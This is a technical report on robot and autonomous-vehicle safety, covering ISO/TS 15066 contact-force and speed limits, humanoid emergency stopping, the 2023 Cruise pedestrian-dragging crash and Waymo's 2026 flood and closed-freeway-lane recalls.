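Industrial robot standards already set limits of this kind. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that the 2025 revision of the main standard, ISO 10218-2, includes the specification's contact limits unchanged as Annex M. The revision also no longer treats a robot as safe for collaboration by itself. Because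 even an arm that exerts little force is dangerous when it holds a knife, engineers have to validate the whole application.

The specification describes four ways for people and robots to work together. The robot can stop when someone enters its space, let a person guide it by hand, or slow down as someone approaches. In the fourth, power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person while moving, as long as the contact stays within force and pressure limits.

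The limits are based on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. These measurements covered slow, sustained contact. In the specification, ISO calls contact quasi-static when the robot could clamp a body part against something, and transient when the person can recoil. Zanella and colleagues report that the limits for transient contact, which the specification takes to last less than half a second, are at least twice as high as those for quasi-static contact.

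Engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass $m_R$, the body part has a mass $m_H$, and the spring represents the flesh, with stiffness $k$. The robot arrives at speed $v$ and the person is standing still. As the flesh compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is $m_R v/(m_R+m_H)$. The compression and the force are both greatest at this moment.

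The moving masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought in. The difference is $\tfrac12 m v^2$, where $m$ is the reduced mass of the pair, and in this model all of it has gone into the spring. A spring pressing with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$, so

$$\tfrac12\,m v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{mk}}, \qquad \frac1m = \frac1{m_R} + \frac1{m_H}$$

If $F$ is the highest permitted force, $v$ is the highest permitted speed at contact.

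Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for each part of the body. For the chest, the limit is 140 N for sustained contact, which doubles to 280 N for a brief impact. The stiffness is 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m, and the mass is 40 kg. With a reduced mass of 10 kg, the speed limit is

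$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{10 \times 25{,}000}} = \frac{280}{500} = 0.56\ \text{m/s}$$

A reduced mass of 10 kg against a 40 kg chest means the robot's effective mass is 13.3 kg. Under the specification, effective mass is the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts carrying 3.3 kg would have this effective mass. The table gives the same arm's speed limits for contact with other parts of the body, again with the force limit doubled.

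| Body region | Sustained force limit | Stiffness | Mass | Speed limit for brief contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.56 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.70 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.32 m/s |

The arm is allowed to hit a hand more than twice as fast as a chest. The force limits are equal and the hand is stiffer, but a hand weighs little and moves out of the way. A standing person's lower leg can't do that, so the specification assigns it the mass of the whole body. The face has a limit of only 65 N. If that limit isn't doubled, the same arm could approach a face at no more than 0.13 m/s.

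A speed limit, like the 0.5 m/s cap described earlier, works regardless of why the robot is moving too fast. It would slow an arm that had loaded another robot's range, even if nobody had noticed the mix-up. It would also slow an arm that was acting on an invented value or a misread scene, as long as the part that enforces the limit doesn't depend on the model.

### Where the formula is weak

The formula assumes the person can recoil. If the robot pins somebody's chest against a wall, the body can't move away, and the flesh has to absorb all the robot's energy. For such cases, Zanella and colleagues recommend using the robot's full effective mass and the limit for sustained contact. For the arm above, that gives 140/√(13.3 × 25,000), or 0.24 m/s, less than half the earlier speed.

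A robot that pins someone can press too hard even if it moves slowly, because the joint controller keeps pushing after the impact. The hip torque of 100 N·m produced 125 N at the foot, slightly below the chest's sustained limit. At the motor's maximum of 170 N·m, the push would be about 212 N, which exceeds that limit. The robot therefore needs a limit on torque or force as well as on speed.

The calculated speed limit can also be wrong because of how the robot's effective mass is estimated. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which estimating it as half the moving mass was often too cautious and made robots slower than necessary. In some arm positions, though, the effective mass is higher than this estimate, so the calculated speed is too high. Engineers can compute the effective mass for each position and direction if they have an accurate model of the arm and its load.

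A permanent speed limit is also expensive for a factory because the robot has to move slowly even when nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that some researchers instead have the robot switch between monitoring its distance to people and limiting the force of contact. This lets the robot move faster when people are far away, but it depends on sensors detecting them in time.

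ISO expected the force values to change as research progressed. From 2015 to 2019, the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF tested more than 100 people with a pendulum for impacts and a pressing device for pinches. DGUV's *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* reports that the tests produced limits for both kinds of contact at all 29 places on the body, along with new stiffness values. The impact limits therefore no longer have to be set by doubling a figure for slow pressure.

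The Mainz measurements came from adults, so they are a poor guide to what a small child can tolerate. Lim gives the force of a G1's kick as about 100 N, which is below the sustained limit for an adult abdomen and hard to reconcile with a boy doubled up in pain. The figure may also be too low for a fast kick. If a foot with an effective mass of 3 kg hit an adult abdomen at 3 m/s, the formula would give a peak force of about 500 N, more than twice the limit for brief contact. The mass and speed are guesses, but with that mass the foot would have to move at less than about 0.6 m/s to stay at 100 N, which is very slow for a spinning kick.

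### Why the limits fit walking robots poorly

ISO wrote the specification for industrial robots, most of which stand on a fixed base. When something goes wrong with such a robot, a safety circuit can cut the power and brakes hold the arm still, but a humanoid falls over when it loses power.

A fall can easily exceed the contact limits. If effective mass is taken as half the moving mass, a 47 kg H1 has an effective mass of 23.5 kg and could touch a person's chest at no more than 0.46 m/s. If it tipped over like a rigid pole 1.8 m long, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. Work on self-protective falling shows that a robot can learn to fall more gently, but the purpose of that research is to protect the robot rather than people nearby.

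Machine safety standards generally assume that a machine without power is safe, but a humanoid has to keep balancing to be safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap. The researchers, who work at Siemens, built a 3 m by 1.5 m work cell for a G1 humanoid, with a light curtain across the open side. When someone breaks the beam, a safety controller sends a wireless signal, and the robot's balance policy brings it to a standing halt.

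They used the cell to find out which parts of the stop could be certified with existing methods. Detecting a person and deciding to stop posed no special problem. They compared the cell with a conventional Siemens emergency stop, in which two switches cut the power. Those switches have an estimated dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one failure in 79,000 years of continuous operation. In the humanoid cell, a wireless receiver and a balance policy replace the switches. Nobody has established a failure rate for that combination, and it runs on an ordinary computer that isn't rated for safety functions.

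The humanoid also takes a long time to stop. The light curtain, safety controller and wireless link together need about 0.1 seconds, and the robot itself needs another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, so the worst case is about 1.1 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s. At that speed, someone could cover almost 1.8 m, more than the depth of the cell, before the robot stops. If the robot is walking toward the person, the gap closes even faster.

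Much of the delay comes from walking. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one in the middle of a step first has to put its foot down where it can keep its balance. A faster stop is safer only up to a point, because stopping too abruptly can knock the robot over.

Ding and colleagues interrupted the G1's connection to the safety controller in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are far too few to show that failures are rare. A robot that failed one time in ten would still pass all twelve trials 28% of the time. The researchers left a full set of stopping distances for a later study.

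Another approach is to check continuously whether the robot could still stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) start with a fixed fallback controller that tries to bring the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. They define a state's stoppability as the probability that this controller succeeds without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint exceeding its limits. To estimate this probability, they copy states from the robot's normal work into a simulation, trigger the fallback from each one and record the outcome.

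Most of these simulated stops succeed, so they provide little data on where stopping begins to fail. The researchers therefore run more simulations from states where the monitor's predictions were worst. The trained monitor can then trigger the fallback before the robot reaches a position where it couldn't stop. They also ran it on a real G1. However, its estimates apply only to one fallback controller and one known task, and neither covers a robot hanging from a crane. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, add that a prediction learned from data doesn't provide the failure rate that certification requires.

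The robot in REK's video was an exception to this. While it hung from the crane, the harness carried its weight, so cutting the power would probably have left it hanging limp. A conventional emergency stop would have worked until the crane began to tip.

### The unfinished humanoid standard

ISO is working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. The proposal for it, published by BSI, the British standards body, describes the gaps in existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the industrial robot standards don't deal with the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't apply in factories. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and far fewer with standards, which lag behind the technology.

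*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the working group, says work on the new standard began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable. That would mean publication around mid-2028. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft that had just gone out for consultation. The wider vote among ISO's members comes later, so requirements can still change. European standards bodies began work in January 2026 on adopting the document as a European standard, according to the German institute DIN.

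Even the finished standard would not have covered the kick in Xinjiang. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and an amusement park is open to the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, which may have included this one if the parents are right about the staff. This first part of the standard deals only with the robot. ISO plans a second part on how companies integrate such robots into a particular job, the stage where the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 puts much of the responsibility for fixed arms.

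China, where both children were hurt, is developing its own rules. In August 2026, its industry ministry proposed drawing up at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). On 2 December, the ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones for the ethical design of humanoids, mechanical safety and electrical safety. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the public can comment from 3 to 9 December. The consultation covers plans to write the standards, so any binding limit on how hard a humanoid may hit a bystander still has to be drafted.

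## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023

A car can stop without falling over, unlike a humanoid, but a driverless car also has to decide when to move again. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released Exponent's analysis, with confidential parts redacted, alongside a law firm's investigation of how the company had dealt with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the two documents into a single timeline. Koopman had no other data, and so disagrees with Exponent mostly about the car's design rather than the facts.

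### Before the impact

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car on the right. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
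|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software sends brake and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It stops | 0 mph |
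| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | rising to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | A wheel-speed mismatch triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest | 0 mph |

Cruise's software used a learned model to predict where nearby people and vehicles would go. The model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating while she was still in front of it. The car gained 8 mph in the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the lane.

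The prediction was correct, but Koopman objects that speeding up left the car less time to deal with a surprise, such as the pedestrian noticing the Nissan and running back. Speeding up may also have broken California's traffic rules, though their wording leaves some room for argument. They require drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take whatever other action is necessary to protect them.

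About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian became consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's route, but not whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other. The Nissan struck the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

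Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the software was tracking her only intermittently. It last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked because the software had detected an unidentified object in the road ahead.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by sending a brake command at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in front of it. It sent one about half a second after she landed. Koopman concludes that the car could physically have stopped in time, which is true but leaves no time for recognising the obstacle. By Exponent's braking figures, a brake command 0.2 seconds after she landed would have led to an impact at about 11 mph instead of 18.6 mph, with roughly a third of the energy.

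Braking when the Nissan hit her would have helped far more. At 17.6 mph, the robotaxi needed a little over a second of braking to stop, and it had 2.9 seconds. These figures are hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the second collision might have been unavoidable even then. Its finding about human drivers is easier to accept. People typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so even a reasonable driver would probably have hit her.

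### Why the software chose to pull over

After a collision, a separate part of the software decided what the car should do next. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who or what else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it seemed. The car often pulled over out of traffic, but sometimes it stayed where it was.

The software registered a side impact and began an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre that takes the car to the edge of the road. If it had registered a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. Presumably the designers reasoned that someone struck by the side of a car ends up beside it rather than underneath.

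The software worked out where the impact had occurred from the pedestrian's tracked position just before contact. By then, the car's body blocked most of the view from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. The lidar detected only her raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

The software calculated the wrong position for the pedestrian, and recognising her as a person wouldn't have corrected this, because it was already responding as if it had hit a person. When choosing a response to a collision, it distinguished only between vehicles or other large objects and everything else, and it treated everything else, including objects it couldn't identify, as a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

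The car's map also contained an error. The car was already in the outermost lane, so stopping there should have required no further movement. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software didn't accept the car's position as a place to stop. Cruise described this as a contributing factor rather than a leading cause. Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable, so a car must be able to cope with them.

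The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it moved again. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them, and the car kept going.

A speed of 7.7 mph is less than a third of the street's 25 mph limit, so an ordinary speed bound would have allowed it. Even a walking-pace cap after the collision would have let the car drag her, because it took seven seconds to cover the 20 feet, an average of about 2 mph. The only safe speed was zero, and to command it, the software would have needed some indication that a person might be under the car. By contrast, the Waymo robotaxis that entered floodwater in 2026 had detected the hazard but gave it too little weight.

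### The wheel that stopped the car

Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop. It stopped after 20 feet because its wheels were turning by different amounts.

About 3.8 seconds after the impact, the traction control system reacted to the pedestrian's body resisting the car's motion. The left rear wheel was spinning on top of her leg, so its total rotation increasingly differed from that of the other three wheels. By 5.8 seconds, the difference was large enough for the software to register a malfunction and stop the car. According to the law firm's report, as quoted in The Autopian, the diagnostic had indicated a failed wheel speed sensor. Luu's notes on the same report give the same explanation and add that firefighters needed heavy rescue tools to free the pedestrian.

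When a car drives nearly straight, all four wheels should turn by about the same amount. If three wheels have turned far enough for 4 m of travel and the fourth far enough for 6 m, either the fourth sensor is wrong or that wheel is slipping. The software can stop the car without knowing which, and without recognising a person or relying on the lidar, the object tracking or the map. Cruise had designed the diagnostic to find broken parts, but in this case the sensor was working, and the diagnostic served as a plausibility check on the car's movement.

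An accidental check like this has gaps. The car had already been moving for four seconds when the software reacted. If the pedestrian had been under the middle of the car and not touching the wheels, the wheels might have turned normally.

The software's response to the supposed malfunction was also partly a matter of luck. Cruise ranked malfunctions into five "degraded states" by how well the car could still drive. In the third state, the car pulls over to the side of the road. In the fourth, it slows gradually to a stop while steering away from high-risk areas such as junctions. In the fifth, it stops quickly in its lane.

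Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop, but Koopman argues that it was the gradual one. The timing supports Koopman, because the car took three seconds to stop, while hard braking from 7.7 mph would have taken about half a second. If Koopman is right and Cruise had ranked a failed wheel sensor one level lower, the prescribed response would have been another pull-over. When engineers build such comparisons deliberately, as they do for car throttles, they can choose a response that is safe for every likely cause of a mismatch.

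### When staying still is safer

A pull-over is supposed to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The California DMV's draft rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), define this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. This definition covers only the risk of another crash, and moving the car increases the danger to someone already trapped under it.

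A simple calculation shows when pulling over is the worse choice. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under or against the car, and $D$ the harm that moving would do to them. Let $q$ be the probability of a second crash if the car stays in its lane, and $C$ the harm from that crash. Ignoring other risks, pulling over is worse when

$$pD > qC$$

Suppose dragging a trapped person and having a second crash are equally serious. After a scrape with a truck on a freeway, the chance that someone is under the car might be 0.01% and the chance of a second crash 1%, so the car should move. After a car hits a pedestrian on a slow city street, those chances might be 10% and 0.1%, so it should stay. These figures are illustrative, but even a small chance that someone is trapped can be enough to rule out moving.

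Cruise's software apparently treated the side impact as a fact, even though the tracking behind it was unreliable. Koopman proposes the stricter rule that a car shouldn't move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. Under that rule, the car should have stayed still once it lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away.

Staying still can also cause problems. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked streets, and its cars had got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests this pressure may have influenced the decision to have cars clear the road by themselves.

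Koopman also argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving. Cruise's remote operators connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. According to interview notes, one of them saw the pedestrian flung onto the hood and could "see and hear the bumps", although the law firm couldn't confirm this with the operator. A short wait would have given the operators a chance to keep the car still.

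Human approval wouldn't be foolproof. According to notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, the remote staff had classified the crash as a minor collision, and the designed response to those was to pull over. An approval rule would therefore work only if staff could see enough of the area around the car and knew to look for someone underneath. The car would also have to stay still if they were unsure or the connection failed. Staying still could be dangerous on a freeway, so the rule might need exceptions for collisions that clearly involved only vehicles.

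Waymo's response to a collision in January 2026 was closer to what Koopman recommends. One of its cars hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. This was an easier case than Cruise's, because the child got up and walked to the side of the road.

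Software from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, also had trouble with a person on the ground. In May 2025, an electric-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell right beside it. The robotaxi began to move, then stopped without touching the rider, according to Carrier Management (2025). Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at speeds below 0.5 m/s, the software could lose track of a person lying next to the vehicle. A separate system detected impacts and alerted remote staff, but Zoox cited it as protection at higher speeds. The company updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles to improve tracking and prevent movement when someone is close.

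### No fault found, but a recall

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise crash. But a month after the crash, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because of a defect in how it responded to collisions. Both can be true if "fault" means a failure to work as designed. The car's software seems to have followed its design, and the design was inadequate for this situation.

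Koopman calls this a functional insufficiency and argues that safety work has to cover such weaknesses as well as broken parts. Exponent's findings support this view, since it concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving further. Exponent relied on information from Cruise, which had hired it, and its work did not cover Cruise's overall safety systems.

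Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The day after the crash, its engineers had asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and the fleet kept running. Such a collision would have been rare for Cruise at the estimated rate, because its cars had driven just over five million miles. The same rate would mean 2 to 20 such collisions over the 200 million driverless miles Waymo has now covered.

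California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company hadn't told officials about the dragging when it met them the day after the crash. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. By January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation into Cruise's cars (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

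California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. The rules also set standards for training remote staff and require a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The January draft requires this argument to cover the risk of "exacerbating injury" as well as causing one. The Cruise robotaxi worsened the pedestrian's injuries when it pulled over.

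The department's summary doesn't list a general requirement to stay still after hitting someone. Some of the new rules encourage companies to keep their cars moving. Companies have to report vehicles that become immobilised, and when officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. Developers still have to decide what a car should do if it receives such an order while someone may be underneath it.

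## Waymo robotaxis in floodwater and closed freeway lanes in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Cruise car had moved because its software put the pedestrian in the wrong place, but Waymo writes in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the robotaxi "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The water swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio (2026).

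### Slowing down for water instead of stopping

Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to the filing, on faster roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane it might not be able to cross.

The Waymo car slowed, so detecting the water apparently affected its choice of speed. Only stopping would have kept it out of the water, but it chose a speed above zero. No ordinary speed limit would have rejected that speed, or the Cruise car's 7.7 mph.

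Engineers can reduce missed detections with better sensors or more training examples of flooded roads, but these may not help much if the software already detects the water and gives it too little weight. The software may have rated deep water as unlikely or treated stopping on a fast road as very dangerous, but the filing doesn't show which.

### When a stop is worth the risk

Stopping on a fast road is risky because another car may hit the robotaxi from behind. Let $p$ be the probability that the water is too deep to cross, $D$ the harm from driving into deep water, and $S$ the expected harm from stopping. Ignoring the small risk of crossing shallow water, the car should stop when

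$$pD > S, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{S}{D}$$

In this illustrative example, a rear-end crash counts as 1 unit of harm and driving into deep water counts as 20, because the water can carry off a car with people in it. If a hard stop has a 1% chance of causing a rear-end crash, $S$ is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.01/20, or 0.05%.

If a wet patch has a 0.01% chance of being too deep, driving on has an expected harm of 0.002, compared with 0.01 for stopping, so the car should continue. If the chance is 5%, driving on has an expected harm of 1, which is 100 times that of stopping. With these values, a car should drive into water labelled "potentially untraversable" only if fewer than 1 in 2,000 patches with that label are too deep.

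A developer must also choose how readily the software applies the label. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 wet patches, ten of them too deep. A strict setting detects nine of the ten and stops needlessly at 1% of the rest, while a sensitive setting detects all ten but stops needlessly at 5% of the rest. The table shows the total harm from deep water and needless stops, first for hard braking and then for gentle braking, assuming gentle braking causes a tenth as many rear-end crashes.

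| Setting | Deep water entered | Needless stops | Total harm, hard braking | Total harm, gentle braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | about 1,000 | 30 | 21 |
| Sensitive | 0 | about 5,000 | 50 | 5 |

The sensitive setting does more harm than it prevents if the car brakes hard, but it is clearly better if the car brakes gently. The right setting therefore depends on how far ahead the car detects the water. Ignoring reaction time, a car at 40 mph needs about 23 m to stop with hard braking (7 m/s²) and 80 m with gentle braking (2 m/s²).

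Slowing down first is a sensible response to uncertainty because it gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. At 15 mph, a car braking gently stops in 11 m. The San Antonio car slowed and then kept going, but a car has to stop before the edge of the water unless it finds evidence that the water is shallow.

Waymo has had trouble balancing caution against needless waiting before. In December 2025, it recalled software that let cars stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Right after describing the defect, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions that Waymo had designed features to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles. The wording suggests that these features, meant to prevent needless waiting, caused the cars to set off despite the hazard.

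### Thirteen construction zones, then eleven more closed lanes

The first freeway cases were in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo writes that the cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo writes that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

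The filing doesn't name those other hazards. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, recalled that the lanes "were kind of all merging" as the car approached, according to The Washington Times (2026). His account would be consistent with the car moving away from merging traffic and into the cones, but it is one passenger's impression.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix |
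| 18 May | Seven entries in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on its driverless vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
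| 19 November | Waymo files a second closed-lane recall |

Waymo had no finished remedy when it first filed the June recall with NHTSA. Its amended filing of 2 July describes new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Slowing is more useful in a construction zone than in a flood, because a car that has slowed from 65 to 30 mph hits an obstacle with about a fifth of the kinetic energy, while deep water can carry off even a slow car.

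Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes after the remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight such incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three on 9 November. In the last three, cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed, although Waymo had made another change on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes that phrase from the November filing.

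The June update may have made each encounter with a closure safer, though still not safe enough, even though the number of entries changed little, from 13 in 38 days during the spring to 11 in 40 days during the autumn. The fleet had grown in that time, and the counts don't account for how far the cars drove on freeways or how many closures they met.

The California DMV banned Waymo from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and calling its freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, apparently on 9 November. On Highway 280, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

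The restriction took effect on 11 November, and the DMV announced it on 17 November. It covers only California, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market. The California restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy.

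Press reports have mixed up the sizes of these recalls. The Machine Record, an incident register, notes a report that the November recalls cover 3,871 vehicles, but that figure is for the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars. Rivers gives 4,488 for the November recall, which also included sixth-generation cars. The separate flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the related software update on 6 November.

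### Keeping the cars away from the hazard

Waymo first responded to both floods and closures by restricting where and when the cars drove. The industry calls the permitted roads, weather and times a system's operational design domain. Narrowing this domain can address distribution shift without changing the model, by keeping the car out of conditions it handles badly.

Engineers can very quickly restrict where cars drive. Waymo put its interim flood limits in place on 20 April, the day the car drove into the water, using weather controls and map changes. Engineers can also set such limits before they know the cause, because a car that stays off a flooded road is safe from that water whether its software would have missed the water or given it too little weight.

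But somebody has to know about the hazard before the car reaches it. On 20 May, a storm in Atlanta flooded roads before the National Weather Service had issued any alert. An empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, according to Claims Journal (2026). Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped" (Quartz, 2026). It also said official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring, but the other inputs evidently didn't keep the cars away in time.

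Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta newspaper, was in another Waymo that got stuck three times that day. Her account in AJC (2026) shows how a restriction can fail once a trip has begun. The car first got stuck when its safety fallback, pulling over, took it into a flooded church car park. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, which looks more like a missed detection than the recalled defect, in which the car slows. Finally, under a bridge, it took the lane with more water while cars in the other lane were getting through. Staff had to reverse it out twice.

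If alerts came before 90% of floods, limits based on those alerts would prevent 90% of encounters. In the other 10%, the car would rely on the software it had before the limits were added. Flooding from a burst water main can't be forecast, and Waymo didn't answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to such flooding.

Map limits have similar gaps. Engineers can mark fast roads that often flood, but they may leave out one that has never flooded. They can also compare routes with published closures for planned roadworks, and Waymo's July filing includes measures to do this better. But if a crew closes a lane half an hour early, the map is wrong for that half hour. A rolling roadblock like the one on Highway 280 may never appear on a map.

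A ban on all freeways needs much less information, because a map of the freeways is enough. It protects against every closed freeway lane, including ones that nobody reported, but it also prevents all the freeway trips on which nothing would have gone wrong.

Waymo paused service in five cities over flood risk in May. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called a pause "the responsible and right thing to do" in the short term. He added in Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather, and he expected Waymo to need more training, simulation and data. Pauses make some of that data harder to collect, because cars that avoid storms record few flooded roads.

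NHTSA didn't accept the interim flood limits as a complete remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency required Waymo to amend its filing to describe the final remedy. After the Atlanta storm, Waymo said it was still working on further software updates.

### What the filings leave out

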